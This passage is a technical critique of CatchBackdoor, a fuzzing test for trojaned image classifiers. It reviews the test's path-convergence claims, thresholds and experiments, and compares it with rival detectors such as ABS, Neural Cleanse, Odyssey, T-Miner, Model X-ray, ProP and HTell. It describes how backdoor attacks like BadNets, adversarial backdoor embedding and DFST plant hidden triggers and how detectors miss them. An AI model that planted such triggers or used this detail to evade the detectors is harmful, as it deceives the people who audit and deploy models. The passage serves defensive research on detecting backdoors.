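The paper proposes that seeds starting on different benign paths all converge to one critical trojan path, which resembles the path a real trigger activates and leads to the target label. It argues that a well-trained trojaned model has only one trojaned label, so fuzzing will naturally converge to that label's path. This doesn't follow, because a model can have exactly one target label and still give fuzzed images other labels, as it does with clean images.

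The printed formula is also weaker than the prose. If Ψ(*x*) is the critical path that the fuzzing finds from seed *x*, the two claims about paths are:

- printed: for every *x*₁ there is a different seed *x*₂ with Ψ(*x*₁) = Ψ(*x*₂)
- intended: there is one path *P* such that Ψ(*x*) = *P* for every *x*

The printed version would hold if 500 seeds ended on 250 different paths, with two seeds on each. It would also hold if the seeds ended on ten paths, one for each digit, which is roughly what a tester hopes to see in a clean model.

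The formula also links the shared path to the model's prediction for a triggered image. If this means that the path produces the same prediction, every seed ends at the target label, whichever path it takes. That would be enough for a high label-change rate, which depends only on labels. But Jin and colleagues would then simply be asserting what the test requires. They give no proof and later describe convergence as an assumption, so the claim has to rest on experiments.

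### Swapping one path for another

To test whether paths determine labels, Jin and colleagues altered the network's internal values as it processed 500 clean images. For each image, they set the neurons on its top path (one per layer) to zero and inserted values from the top path of class 1, 5 or 9. They then counted how often the model predicted the inserted class.

| Network | Class 1 | Class 5 | Class 9 |
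|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 96.6% | 94.2% | 86.2% |
| AlexNet, small photographs | 87.4% | 90.4% | 84.4% |

Jin and colleagues say they moved neuron contributions, but a contribution is a derivative, which the next layer never receives. They presumably moved activations.

For comparison, they replaced the top path with randomly chosen neurons, using 50 images per class, and reported a consistency rate of about 10%. For AlexNet, the rate ranged from 0% to 18% across classes and averaged 7.4%. It is unclear which label counted as consistent, since a random path doesn't belong to any class. If it was a chosen target class, the comparison shows that disrupting a few arbitrary neurons doesn't produce the high figures in the table. It shows only that zeroing the path changes the original prediction if the label was the image's original one.

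It is also unclear whether the swap included the output layer. The definition of a neural path excludes this layer, but the example paths in the supplement end with the output neuron for the predicted label. If the swap did include it, moving a high value from one output neuron to another would nearly guarantee the new label, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

Even taken at face value, the experiment worked about as well for three ordinary classes. If every class has a path that produces its label, fuzzing a ten-class model could settle on any of at least ten paths. Jin and colleagues inserted the chosen path by hand, so the result doesn't show that fuzzing would find the target label's path rather than another.

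### How close the fuzzed paths come

A second experiment compared the paths found by fuzzing with those of real trojans. Jin and colleagues trojaned LeNet-5 with five different attacks, each with a trojan rate of 5% and a target label of 0. They started the fuzzing from a clean digit, from random noise, and from an image belonging to another dataset. After each round, they measured the overlap between the top fuzzed path and the trojan's path as intersection over union (IoU):

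IoU = (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in at least one set)

The IoU rose until about round 35 and then stayed around 0.6 for all three kinds of seed. Two sets of 100 neurons with an IoU of 0.6 share 75 neurons, since 75/125 = 0.6. This is considerable agreement, but a quarter of the neurons in each set still differ when the path has stopped changing.

Jin and colleagues conclude from the similar scores that the critical path doesn't depend on the seed. This doesn't follow, because two fuzzed paths could each match 75 of the trojan's 100 neurons but share only 50 of them.

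Some individual seeds did better. In the supplement's LeNet-5 example, fuzzing from a handwritten 0 and fuzzing from noise led to the same top path, which a real triggered image also activated.

The main weakness of the overlap experiment is that it has no baseline. Unrelated inputs can share neurons. In the same example, the noise image and a real 2 had the same top neurons in the first two layers, although Jin and colleagues call their paths very different. Images with the same label also tend to share neurons near the output, because those neurons produce the label. Part of the 0.6 may therefore arise because the model labels the fuzzed image 0. Comparing the fuzzed paths with those of clean 0s would help settle this. Fuzzing many seeds in a clean model and measuring how closely their paths agree would also help.

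A similar doubt applies to a measurement on AlexNet. Jin and colleagues compared the ten most critical neurons in the second-to-last layer for 100 test inputs and 100 triggered images. More than half of the neurons matched in each of four trojaned models. But this layer feeds directly into the output, so a shared label could explain much of the overlap.

One of their illustrations, a t-SNE plot of the internal features of a trojaned LeNet-5, does include genuine images of the target class. The t-SNE method shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbors together. The test inputs overlapped with the triggered images, and the genuine target-class images formed a separate cluster, so the fuzzing seems to have reproduced some of the trigger's effect in this model. However, the plot covers only one model, and t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters.

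### Where the labels go

The most direct evidence is the case study mentioned earlier, in which fuzzing moved most predictions to the target label, 0, in two trojaned LeNet-5 models but not in a clean one. The two attacks were BadNets and Bullseye Polytope, a clean-label attack, both with a trojan rate of 5%. Because the clean model's predictions did not mostly move to 0, it is less likely that 0 is just the digit that fuzzed images usually turn into. But there was only one clean model, and both trojans had the same target. A more convincing test would trojan the network with each of the ten targets and check that the most common label after fuzzing matches the target.

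*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a test of this kind that altered images in a simpler way, using untargeted adversarial attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success. In trojaned models, more than 40% of the altered images got the target label, whichever of the ten labels that was. An even spread over the nine wrong labels would give each one 11%. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes the same finding in nearly the same words, so the two papers probably amount to one piece of evidence. The 2024 paper also reports that a clean model spread its altered images almost evenly over the wrong labels.

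This is evidence, independent of CatchBackdoor, that inputs drift toward the target label. The neural paths may not be necessary, since these attacks produced a drift without ranking any neurons. But a share just above 40% would not reach CatchBackdoor's 50% threshold, so following paths may still strengthen the effect. To find out, a researcher would have to run both methods on the same models, with changes of the same size.

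*Progressive Backdoor Erasing* attributes the drift to "backdoor neurons", which the adversarial changes tend to activate, so the altered images act like triggered ones. Jin and colleagues give a similar account but are unsure it holds for some attacks. They suggest that for clean-label attacks, the critical path may not be strongly related to the target label, so the fuzzing may settle on a misleading path.

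### A larger region for the target label

The drift can also be explained by how a classifier divides the space of possible inputs, rather than by particular neurons. Each label has its own region of that space. If planting a trojan enlarges the target label's region, large disturbances in many directions will move inputs into it, whether or not they resemble the trigger.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, mapped such regions for seven attacks on two ten-class datasets. They took three clean images *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ and looked at the plane through them, which consists of all images of the form

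*x*₁ + *a*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *b*(*x*₃ − *x*₁)

for different numbers *a* and *b*. They extended the plane well beyond the three images and recorded the model's label at each point of a grid. In trojaned models, the areas with the three images' own labels were noticeably smaller than in clean models, and the target label filled much of the surroundings. The method uses only predicted labels and doesn't involve any search for a trigger.

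Su and colleagues think that the trojan creates a shortcut from every class to the target label, so that even a minor change can move an image there. They also cite Rajabi and colleagues, who found that triggered images lie farther from a boundary between labels than clean images do, as one would expect if the target region is large. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a related finding that an adversarial attack needs substantially more steps to change a triggered image's label than a clean image's.

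Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, explain how the enlargement could arise in the last part of the network, the head. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features *h*, and a simple head computes a score for each label *i* from weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *b*ᵢ, the bias:

score of label *i* = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

If the trigger changes the features by δ, the target label *t* beats another label *j* when

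(*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ) · *h* + (*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ) · δ + (*b*ₜ − *b*ⱼ) > 0

The first term is usually negative for an image of class *j*, so the other two have to outweigh it. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that δ is nearly perpendicular to the features of clean images, so the target's weights may barely respond to it at first. Training on poisoned examples can fix this by enlarging *w*ₜ, changing some of its entries, or raising *b*ₜ. These changes can also raise the target's score for inputs unrelated to the trigger.

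Suppose a classifier head has three labels and three features between 0 and 1, and each label's score is its own feature. Clean images have at least 0.9 for the feature of their class and at most 0.1 for the others. Uniformly random features produce each label a third of the time. If the attack raises the target label's bias by 0.5, clean images keep their labels, because 0.9 is still more than 0.1 + 0.5. A trigger that adds 0.6 to the target's feature would fail on clean images without the extra bias, because the target would score at most 0.7 and the correct label at least 0.9. With the bias, the trigger always works, because the target scores at least 1.1 and the correct label at most 1. But random features now produce the target label 79% of the time.

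Yu and colleagues observed this kind of concentration in real trojaned models when they fed random features directly into the head, without seeds, gradients or fuzzing. Their tests and those of Su and colleagues are based on enlarged regions and are separate from CatchBackdoor, but the same enlargement could explain CatchBackdoor's results.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Both explanations can be true of the same model. If an attack strengthens the weight from one feature to the target label, it enlarges the target's region and also creates an influential neuron that fuzzing could find. The explanations differ most clearly when the attack raises the bias, as in the example, because the target's region then grows without any neuron becoming more important.

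The existing results are hard to interpret. Detecting adversarial backdoor embedding requires following several neurons per layer, which suggests paths, but steering more neurons may also disturb the image more. Jin and colleagues found that their test inputs excited the top neuron in the second-to-last layer even more strongly than real triggers did, so the disturbances may be larger than needed to imitate the trigger. But if the target's region filled most of the input space, noise images should often get the target label before any fuzzing. The supplement's single noise image did not, which is weak evidence, but a tester could easily label thousands. Even if the labels were evenly spread, the target's region could still be enlarged in the head, because noise images may produce only a narrow range of features.

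A better test would disturb the same seeds at random, by the same amount as CatchBackdoor does. The label-change rate should be much lower than CatchBackdoor's if the neural path matters, and similar if the size of the region is enough to explain the changes. A researcher could also set the neurons on the critical trojan path to zero and repeat the fuzzing with the remaining neurons. The drift should largely disappear if it depends on those neurons, and persist if it comes from a raised bias.

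A researcher could also test the region explanation on a clean model by slightly raising the bias of one label, so that the model still classifies clean images correctly but gives that label to most random features. If fuzzing then moved most seeds to that label, an enlarged region would be enough to produce a high label-change rate without a trigger, and CatchBackdoor would wrongly flag the model as trojaned.

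## Which other tests look for one label that attracts altered inputs?

CatchBackdoor is one of several tests that disturb a classifier and check how its predictions change. Some count the inputs that end up with one particular label, and others count every input whose label changes. The older tests start from clean images or artificial text, while two recent ones need no examples of the task.

### Rebuilding a trigger from one neuron

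Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation), the test whose decision rule most resembles the label-change rate. The tester runs a clean image through the model, overwrites one neuron's activation with a series of values, and records how each label's score changes. If one label's score rises sharply regardless of the image, the neuron is suspect.

A clean model can also contain suspect neurons, because a neuron that detects a distinctive feature of a class, such as the wings of an airplane, can have the same effect. The tester therefore searches for a change to the image that activates the suspect neuron, and applies this rebuilt trigger to clean images of the other classes. The trigger's success rate is the share of these images that the model then assigns to the suspect label. Liu and colleagues treat the model as trojaned if the trigger consistently causes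 it to assign that label.

This success rate and the label-change rate both measure how many altered inputs the classifier gives the same label. In ABS, the tester builds one trigger for a label they already suspect, and that trigger has to work on every image, as a real patch does. In CatchBackdoor, the tester changes each seed separately and learns the label only from the final count. A high success rate in ABS is therefore closer to demonstrating an attack than a high label-change rate is, but the ABS test depends on finding the right neuron first.

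Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models. With one clean image per label, it detected more than 90% of the trojaned models in most settings and all of them in many. They also scanned 30 downloaded models of unknown status and found suspicious behavior in at least one. However, with one image per label, a ten-class model leaves only nine images from other classes, so the success rate can change only in steps of about 11 percentage points.

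The method also makes two strong assumptions. The first is that each target label has only one trigger, which works on images of any class. The second is that exciting a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. Liu and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks might violate these assumptions. Adversarial backdoor embedding is a likely example, since CatchBackdoor's rate for it was high only when the tester followed several neurons per layer.

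Liu and colleagues posted a later version of the program on GitHub after using it in the TrojAI competition. Its search for the trigger still excites the suspect neuron, and now also raises the target label's score directly. They made this change to improve performance, and it probably does find triggers that exciting the neuron alone would miss. But it also makes a high success rate weaker evidence of a trojan, because a search that aims at a label can often reach it in a clean model too.

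The best-known rival test avoids this problem by measuring the size of the trigger instead of its success rate. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends more than 99% of clean images to it. In a clean model, this patch usually has to be large because it must override the features of the real object. For an attacker's target label, a patch about as big as the trigger is enough. The tester therefore looks for an unusually small patch. Each label's anomaly index is the distance of its patch size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. The tester marks a label as infected if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the patches for ten labels cover 16, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100, 100, 110, 110 and 120 pixels. The median size is 100 and the median distance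 is 10, so the smallest patch has an index of 84/14.8, or 5.7, while the next smallest has an index of 1.3.

In the original experiments, all six trojaned models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. Liu and colleagues later got weaker results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using triggers that covered 6% of the image. Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of these trojans when given all 50,000 training images, but only 20% when given one image per label. It could also reconstruct a natural feature instead of the trigger, such as something like an airplane's wing in 40% of runs on one model.

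Yu and colleagues retested Neural Cleanse in 2026 against a wider range of attacks. It detected all the trojaned digit classifiers. On three harder datasets, it detected only 53% to 61% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 13% to 18% of the clean ones. Unusual size is therefore no more reliable a sign than a high rate, at least for attacks that do not use a small patch.

### Counting any changed label

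A test that counts every changed label can also detect trojans that send different classes to different labels. Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), in *Odyssey*, based such a test on the smallest change that gives each clean image a different label. They found that these changes point in more similar directions in trojaned models than in clean ones, so a single change can alter the labels of many images in a trojaned model.

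A two-dimensional example shows why the direction matters. Suppose one image's shortest route points along (1, 0) and another's along (0.8, 0.6). Adding these directions and scaling the sum to length 1 gives about (0.95, 0.32). A step of length 1 in this shared direction moves each image 0.95 along its own shortest route. If the second route pointed along (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the directions would partly cancel, and the shared step would move each image only 0.45 along its route.

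To test a model, the tester computes these routes for a batch of 40 clean images per class, combines them into one change, and rescales that change to a preset size. The tester repeats this up to ten times, or until the model misclassifies more than half of the batch. The tester then adds the same change to the remaining clean images and flags the model as trojaned if it misclassifies at least half of them.

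This error rate is close to the flip rate and depends just as heavily on the size of the change, so the tester must fix the size in advance. Unlike the flip rate, it compares the new predictions with the correct labels instead of the model's earlier predictions. It does not identify the attacker's target label, but a tester could get some of this information from the same predictions by also counting which wrong labels appear.

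Edraki and colleagues trained 3,460 models, about half of them clean. Their test classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 models correctly and caught 99.4% of those whose trigger sent each class to a different label. It was less accurate on classifiers of handwritten digits (86.4%) and small pictures of clothing (85.3%). It wrongly flagged about 20% of the clean digit classifiers. It flagged none of the clean clothing classifiers but missed between 18% and 29% of the trojaned ones, depending on how the trigger mapped the labels.

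The tests on those two datasets used the same preset size and 50% threshold. The threshold was evidently too low for the digit models and too high for the clothing models, even though both tasks have ten classes and small grayscale images. This gives reason to doubt any fixed threshold, including CatchBackdoor's, that a tester applies to a new dataset without trying it on clean models.

The test also did worse on models that Edraki and colleagues had not made. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 73% over TrojAI's first three rounds, and to 61% in the next round, whose models had been trained to resist adversarial examples. Guessing would achieve about 50%. Edraki and colleagues suggest that five clean images per class were too few to find the shared direction, and that the adversarial training had changed the shape of the boundaries.

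*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in text classifiers, where an attacker's trigger is a word or short phrase. In one example, a model correctly labels a scathing film review negative, but labels it positive with 95% confidence once someone adds the word "screenplay". Because words are discrete, a tester cannot find the trigger by adjusting a word in tiny steps, as they could with a pixel.

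Azizi and colleagues instead trained a second network to rewrite text. It starts from artificial nonsense, so the tester needs neither the classifier's training data nor clean examples. Training uses the suspect classifier to check whether each rewrite has moved the text from a chosen source class to a chosen target class. The second network also learns to keep most of the original text, so it tends to add a few effective words rather than write something new.

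The tester then collects the added words and keeps those that change the label of most texts from the source class to the target class. For a two-class sentiment model, this avoids the difficulty with the label-change rate described earlier, because every text starts in the source class and counts toward the target only if its label changes.

Azizi and colleagues found that clean text classifiers can also have words that change almost every prediction, because the classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. They therefore do not treat a high rate as sufficient evidence. The tester also looks at how the model represents these words in its internal layers, which requires white-box access, and flags the model only if some of the words stand out from the rest. The full test classified 98.75% of 1,100 models correctly, across five tasks and three kinds of network.

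The two-part rule is also relevant to image classifiers. If a single change can alter the label a clean model gives to most inputs, a high rate of label changes is not enough to distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness. CatchBackdoor's rule has no second check of this kind.

### Measuring concentration from predicted labels

An auditor with only black-box access can use Model X-ray, a test by Su and colleagues, but none of the tests above. Model X-ray maps the predicted labels on a plane through three clean images. The full procedure uses 20 planes, or 60 clean images in total, with a grid of 100 by 100 points on each plane.

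Su and colleagues measure the result in two ways. The first is the share of the plane that still has one of the three images' own labels. The second is the Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly the labels divide the plane:

entropy = log(*p*₁^α + *p*₂^α + … + *p*ₘ^α) / (1 − α)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the plane with label *i*, and α is normally 10. With natural logarithms, ten equal shares have an entropy of 2.30. If one label has 85% of the plane, the entropy is about 0.18. The tester averages each measure over the 20 planes and flags the model if the average is at or below a threshold.

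Raising the shares to the tenth power makes small ones negligible, so the entropy depends almost entirely on the largest share. This allows a rough comparison with the label-change rate. If one label clearly dominates and has share *p*, the entropy is approximately −(10/9) × log *p*. Su and colleagues' thresholds then correspond to the following largest shares:

| Dataset | Classes | Entropy threshold | Equivalent largest share |
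|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.873 | about 46% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 2.040 | about 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.194 | about 34% |

The threshold for ten classes is close to CatchBackdoor's 50%, although the two tests alter the images very differently. But 50% would have been much too high for the other two datasets. Something besides the number of classes also affects the threshold, because the equivalent share is higher for 100 classes than for 43.

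Su and colleagues chose thresholds using a small set of models, then tested models from a public collection. They reported accuracies of 87.5% for CIFAR-10, 93.75% for traffic signs and 100% for CIFAR-100. All three are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 verdicts.

Their main experiments were larger, comparing 20 clean models with 20 trojaned ones for each combination of attack and dataset. They reported the AUROC, which does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over seven attacks, the entropy scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on the four datasets, and the area measure between 0.89 and 0.98. Neural Cleanse scored between 0.77 and 0.89 on the same models, even though it had access to their weights.

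The two measures perform differently when an attack has many target labels. In a smaller experiment with ten models per type of attack, entropy scored 0.42, slightly worse than chance, on attacks that sent each of ten classes to a different label, while the area measure still scored 0.75. Altered images may keep their original labels less often even when no single label dominates.

### Doing without clean inputs

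If a trojan enlarges the target label's region, an auditor might not need realistic inputs. In *ProP*, Ren and Li (2024) fed arbitrary images or random noise to the model, added noise to the activations in every layer, and measured the share of predictions that went to each label. In their experiments, this distribution hardly depended on the input once the noise was strong enough. Trojaned models assigned almost every input to the target label, while clean models spread their predictions more widely.

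The noise had a standard deviation of 100, so strong that the input contributes almost nothing to the result and the test mainly measures how the network's weights divide the noise among the labels. Biases of ordinary size would also have little effect, so the test might miss a trojan that works mainly by raising the target label's bias, as in the three-label example in the previous section.

Ren and Li combined the label shares into a "benign score":

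benign score = (1 − *p*ₘₐₓ) × (*s*ᵣₑₛₜ / *s*ₐₗₗ)

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the largest share, *s*ₐₗₗ is the standard deviation of all the shares, and *s*ᵣₑₛₜ is the standard deviation of the shares without the largest. A low score suggests a trojan. If one label receives every prediction, the score is 0.

The formula can also give 0 for a model whose predictions are almost evenly spread. If one of ten labels receives 19% of the predictions and each of the others receives 9%, *s*ᵣₑₛₜ and the score are both 0 because the other nine shares don't vary. The score is undefined for a uniform distribution because both standard deviations are 0, although Ren and Li say it is 1. An auditor would do better to report *p*ₘₐₓ directly, as the label-change rate does.

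The scores still separated clean models from trojaned ones in the experiments. With ten models per setting, average scores were between 0.305 and 0.576 for clean models on three datasets, and at most 0.099 for models trojaned with five attacks. Ren and Li reported a 100% detection rate with a threshold they set empirically. If they chose it on the same models, which seems likely, the figure is probably too optimistic.

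The separation was also weaker for small networks. Ren and Li trojaned traffic-sign classifiers with different numbers of convolutional layers. The score was 0.003 with nine layers but 0.253 with six, not far below the lowest average for clean models. They conclude that the score is reliable only if the network has enough capacity. This is a problem for testing digit classifiers, which are often small.

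Yu and colleagues went further in 2026 with HTell, mentioned earlier, which feeds random features directly into the head. It averages the probability the head gives each label and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. For one type of network, it uses a related measure that gives more weight to very confident predictions. The tester needs to know the network's design and be able to run the head separately, but doesn't need gradients or images.

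HTell identified 99.03% of 4,850 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. Because these experiments covered four datasets and a wide range of attacks, they are stronger evidence for the enlarged-region idea than the earlier studies, which tested only a few hundred models. Yu and colleagues did not include CatchBackdoor in their comparison.

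In a secondary experiment that bears directly on the label-change rate, Yu and colleagues replaced the average probability with the share of random features that the head assigns to each label. CatchBackdoor's formula uses the same quantity but with different inputs. Using this share, the test identified 96.5% of trojaned models overall and wrongly flagged 4.9% of clean ones, compared with 99.0% and 5.2% using the average probability. For CIFAR-10 alone, it identified only 89.3% of trojaned models, compared with 97.3% using the average probability.

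A label count works well as a sign of a trojan, but it discards useful information. If the target label comes a close second for every random input, its count is 0%, even though its average probability may be far above that of most other labels. An auditor who already has the model's probabilities could record both the label counts and the average probabilities during a fuzzing test, with almost no extra computation.

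Unlike CatchBackdoor, HTell has no universal threshold. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 trojaned models to choose the threshold, the measure and the type of random features for each network design. In one experiment, the threshold was an average probability of 17.9% for images of house numbers and 8.1% for traffic signs, both far below 50%.

The detection rate also depended heavily on how the random features were distributed. For ResNet18, a common image classifier, HTell caught 99.1% of trojaned models with uniformly distributed features but only 81.3% with normally distributed ones. For EfficientNet, another common design, it caught 62.5% with uniform features and 96.8% with normal ones. Random inputs are therefore neutral only if they fall in the range of values that the head usually receives, and an auditor who faces an unfamiliar design may have no trojaned examples for checking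 the choice of distribution.

Yu and colleagues partly addressed this difficulty by ranking the models in a collection instead of comparing each one with a threshold. Even in a collection of 100 clean models and only ten trojaned ones, the trojaned models usually ranked near the top. An auditor can use such a ranking to decide which models to inspect first, but not when to stop.

### How the tests compare

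The table includes CatchBackdoor for comparison. It leaves out accuracy because the researchers used different models, attacks and measures, so the percentages would not be comparable.

| Test | Starting inputs | Alteration | Quantity measured | Flags the model if | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS (2019) | Clean images, as few as one per label | One trigger rebuilt from a suspect neuron | Share of images that move to one label | The trigger works consistently | Weights |
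| Neural Cleanse (2019) | Clean images | Smallest effective patch for each label | Size of each patch | One patch is unusually small | Weights |
| Odyssey (2020) | Clean images | One shared change toward the decision boundary | Share of images with any wrong label | The share is at least 50% | Weights |
| CatchBackdoor (2021) | Clean images or noise | A separate change for each seed | Share of test inputs with the most common label | The share is above 50% | Weights |
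| T-Miner (2021) | Artificial nonsense text | Added words | Share of texts that move between two classes, and how unusual the words look inside the model | Most texts move and the words stand out | Weights |
| Model X-ray (2024) | 60 clean images | Points on planes through three images | Evenness of the labels, or area with the three images' labels | The average is at or below a threshold for the dataset | Predicted labels |
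| ProP (2024) | Any images or noise | Strong noise in every layer | Benign score, from the share of each label | The score is below an empirical threshold | Weights |
| HTell (2026) | None | Random features fed to the head | Usually the average probability of each label | The highest value is above a threshold for the network design | Ability to run the head separately |

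## How well has the test separated trojaned from clean models?

In the 2024 version of CatchBackdoor, Jin and colleagues report that a 50% threshold detected every trojaned model in the set they used to choose that threshold. In a larger comparison, trojaned models had label-change rates of around 90% for simple patch attacks, but only 55% to 61% for an attack that restyles the whole image. Jin and colleagues made all of these trojaned models themselves, and most of the experiments include no clean models.

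### Choosing the threshold

To choose the threshold, Jin and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 trojaned models. They used three attacks: BadNets, the clean-label attack Hidden Trigger, and TrojanNN, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. The trojan rates were 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, so each combination of attack and rate had only three or four models. Every trojan worked more than 90% of the time.

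These conditions favor the test, because the trojans were strong and the attacker poisoned a large share of the training data. TrojanNN also suits a test that looks for influential neurons, because the attack relies on such neurons by design.

In the 2021 version, three trojaned models on the ImageNet animal pictures scored below 50%, so the test missed them. Jin and colleagues suggested that deeper networks have more redundant neurons, which makes the neurons on the trojan's path stand out less. The 2024 version reports no misses, but the reason is unclear because the trojan rates had changed (the 2021 models went up to 70%) and the program apparently had too. If the original explanation was right, the test should again miss trojaned models when the networks are deeper than the ones they tested.

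They also chose the 50% threshold after looking at the scores of these 100 models, then measured its accuracy on the same models. A threshold nearly always looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data. The bias is small if a wide gap separates the scores of trojaned and clean models, but the three misses in 2021 show that the gap can close. It would have been safer to choose the threshold using half of the models and test it on the other half.

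The 2024 version also plots the AUC against the threshold, which is odd. The AUC (the same measure as the AUROC that Su and colleagues used for Model X-ray) already takes every threshold into account, so a set of scores has only one AUC. Jin and colleagues may have computed it from the yes-or-no verdicts at each threshold, in which case it reduces to

AUC = (share of trojaned models flagged + share of clean models passed) / 2

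If the test flagged 48 of the 50 trojaned models and 3 of the 50 clean ones, the average of its true positive and true negative rates would be (0.96 + 0.94)/2, or 0.95. This average is a sensible measure of accuracy at one threshold, but it isn't comparable with the AUCs other researchers report.

The clean models' scores raise a more serious doubt. According to the supplement, Jin and colleagues calculated "the LCR of trojaned label" for both groups. A clean model has no trojaned label, so they may have used the label that the attacks targeted in the other models. This would make the clean models look better than they should. Suppose the attacks targeted the digit 9, and fuzzing moves 60% of a clean model's inputs to 8 and 4% to 9. An auditor who doesn't know the target would take the largest share and flag the model. A researcher who counted only 9s would record 4% and pass it. If the clean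 scores were computed this way, they are weak evidence of how often the test raises false alarms.

### The main comparison

The larger experiment covered seven networks: three small LeNets for the MNIST digits, AlexNet and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and VGG16 and VGG19 for ten animal classes from ImageNet. Jin and colleagues used eleven attacks and eight rival methods, with 500 test inputs per model. Each patch covered less than 1% of the image. It was one pixel of a digit, a 3×3 square of a CIFAR-10 photograph, or a 7×7 square of an animal picture.

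| Attack | How it works | CatchBackdoor's label-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a small patch | Around 90% |
| Adversarial backdoor embedding (ABE) | Trains the network to represent triggered and clean images similarly | 75% to 91% |
| Deep feature space trojan (DFST) | Changes the style of the whole image | 55% to 61% |

The result for ABE is the most impressive, since this attack is meant to hide the trojan from anyone who looks at the network's internal values. The test came much closer to missing DFST, because with 500 inputs a rate of 55% is barely distinguishable from the threshold. This weakness makes sense because CatchBackdoor builds its test inputs by adding a pattern to the pixels, and a change of style is hard to imitate that way. DFST also doesn't work on grayscale images, so the digit classifiers provide no evidence about it.

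The 2021 version reported results for each network, using 100 images per label. For attacks that blend features of one class into images of another, the rate was between 91% and 94% on the LeNets, 87% or 88% on the CIFAR-10 networks, and 76% or 79% on the VGG networks. For ABE, it was between 86% and 91% on the LeNets, 79% on VGG16, and 75% on VGG19. The rates fell as the networks grew, but the images also became larger and more complex, so these figures can't show whether network size was responsible.

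### Larger triggers, noise seeds and fewer poisoned examples

Jin and colleagues varied the size of the trigger on LeNet-5. The label-change rate fell from 87.4% with a 3×3 patch to 56.2% with a 22×22 patch, which covers 62% of a digit image. The test still flagged the model. The fall is surprising because the tester can alter the whole image and doesn't assume a small trigger. One possible reason is that a large patch affects many neurons, while the tester follows only three per layer. The smaller sizes matter more in practice, because an attacker trying to avoid notice would rarely use a patch that covers most of the picture.

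Starting from random noise instead of clean images lowered the rate to about 73% on average. The 2021 version details one case, in which 18 of 20 ResNet-20 models trojaned with Poison Frogs, a clean-label attack, had rates of at least 75%. Jin and colleagues think noise excites irrelevant neurons, which makes it harder to select the right path. The test could still work without clean images if the auditor allows for the uneven starting labels.

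Reducing the trojan rate made little difference. On VGG16, Jin and colleagues tested five attacks, poisoning either 5% or 1% of the training examples. CatchBackdoor's detection rates ranged from 72.0% to 86.2%, averaging 77.6% at the higher trojan rate and 77.8% at the lower one. Evidently, fuzzing can find trojans even when only 1% of the training examples are poisoned. However, Reese and colleagues mention attacks that poison 200 times fewer examples than that, and no experiment in CatchBackdoor tests a rate nearly so low.

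The supplement adds two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT, which divide an image into small squares and compute how the squares relate. The older networks slide filters over the image instead. With 1% of the examples poisoned, CatchBackdoor's rates on the CIFAR-10 version of ViT were 90.2% for BadNets, 78.8% for Hidden Trigger and 79.2% for WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The results for DeiT and for the animal pictures were similar.

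These transformer results are difficult to interpret because the attacker aimed only to turn label 0 into label 9. If the 500 seeds were spread evenly over ten classes, only 50 began as 0s. A rate of 90% would then mean that fuzzing also changed the labels of most seeds from the other classes. Either the trojan spread to those classes during training, or the model tends to give disturbed images the target label, or all the seeds were 0s. Jin and colleagues don't say which classes the seeds came from.

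Another experiment used VGG19 on TinyImageNet, which normally has 200 classes. CatchBackdoor scored 89.6% for BadNets, 73.8% for Hidden Trigger, 68.0% for ABE, 78.6% for WaNet and 75.2% for LIRA, whose trigger is barely visible. It failed on Marksman, an attack with many targets. The five successes are stronger evidence than similar figures on ten classes, and they show that trojaned models can reach the 50% threshold when there are many labels. But there were no clean models with 200 classes for comparison, so the results don't establish that 50% is a good threshold for such models.

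Jin and colleagues also tried to confirm that the test inputs imitate real triggers by retraining trojaned models. In 2021, they retrained the models for 20 passes through the data with 2,000 of the test inputs, and reported that this made them up to 60% more robust to the attacks. This would be expected if the test inputs contained something like the trigger. But they compared this only with retraining on inputs from two rival tests. Reese and colleagues note that retraining on ordinary clean images is also a known way to weaken a trojan, so it would have been a useful control.

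### What the rivals' scores measure

Jin and colleagues conclude that CatchBackdoor detects trojans better than competing methods. They base this on each method's label-change rate, but most of the competing methods don't use that rate to decide whether a model is trojaned.

Neural Cleanse evaluates patches by size and requires each one to send more than 99% of clean images to its label. A successful search should therefore produce a label-change rate near 99% for any label, whether or not the model has a trojan. In the 2021 comparison, Neural Cleanse scored between 17% and 40% for blending attacks and between 0% and 20% for ABE, so these figures can't describe patches that met that requirement.

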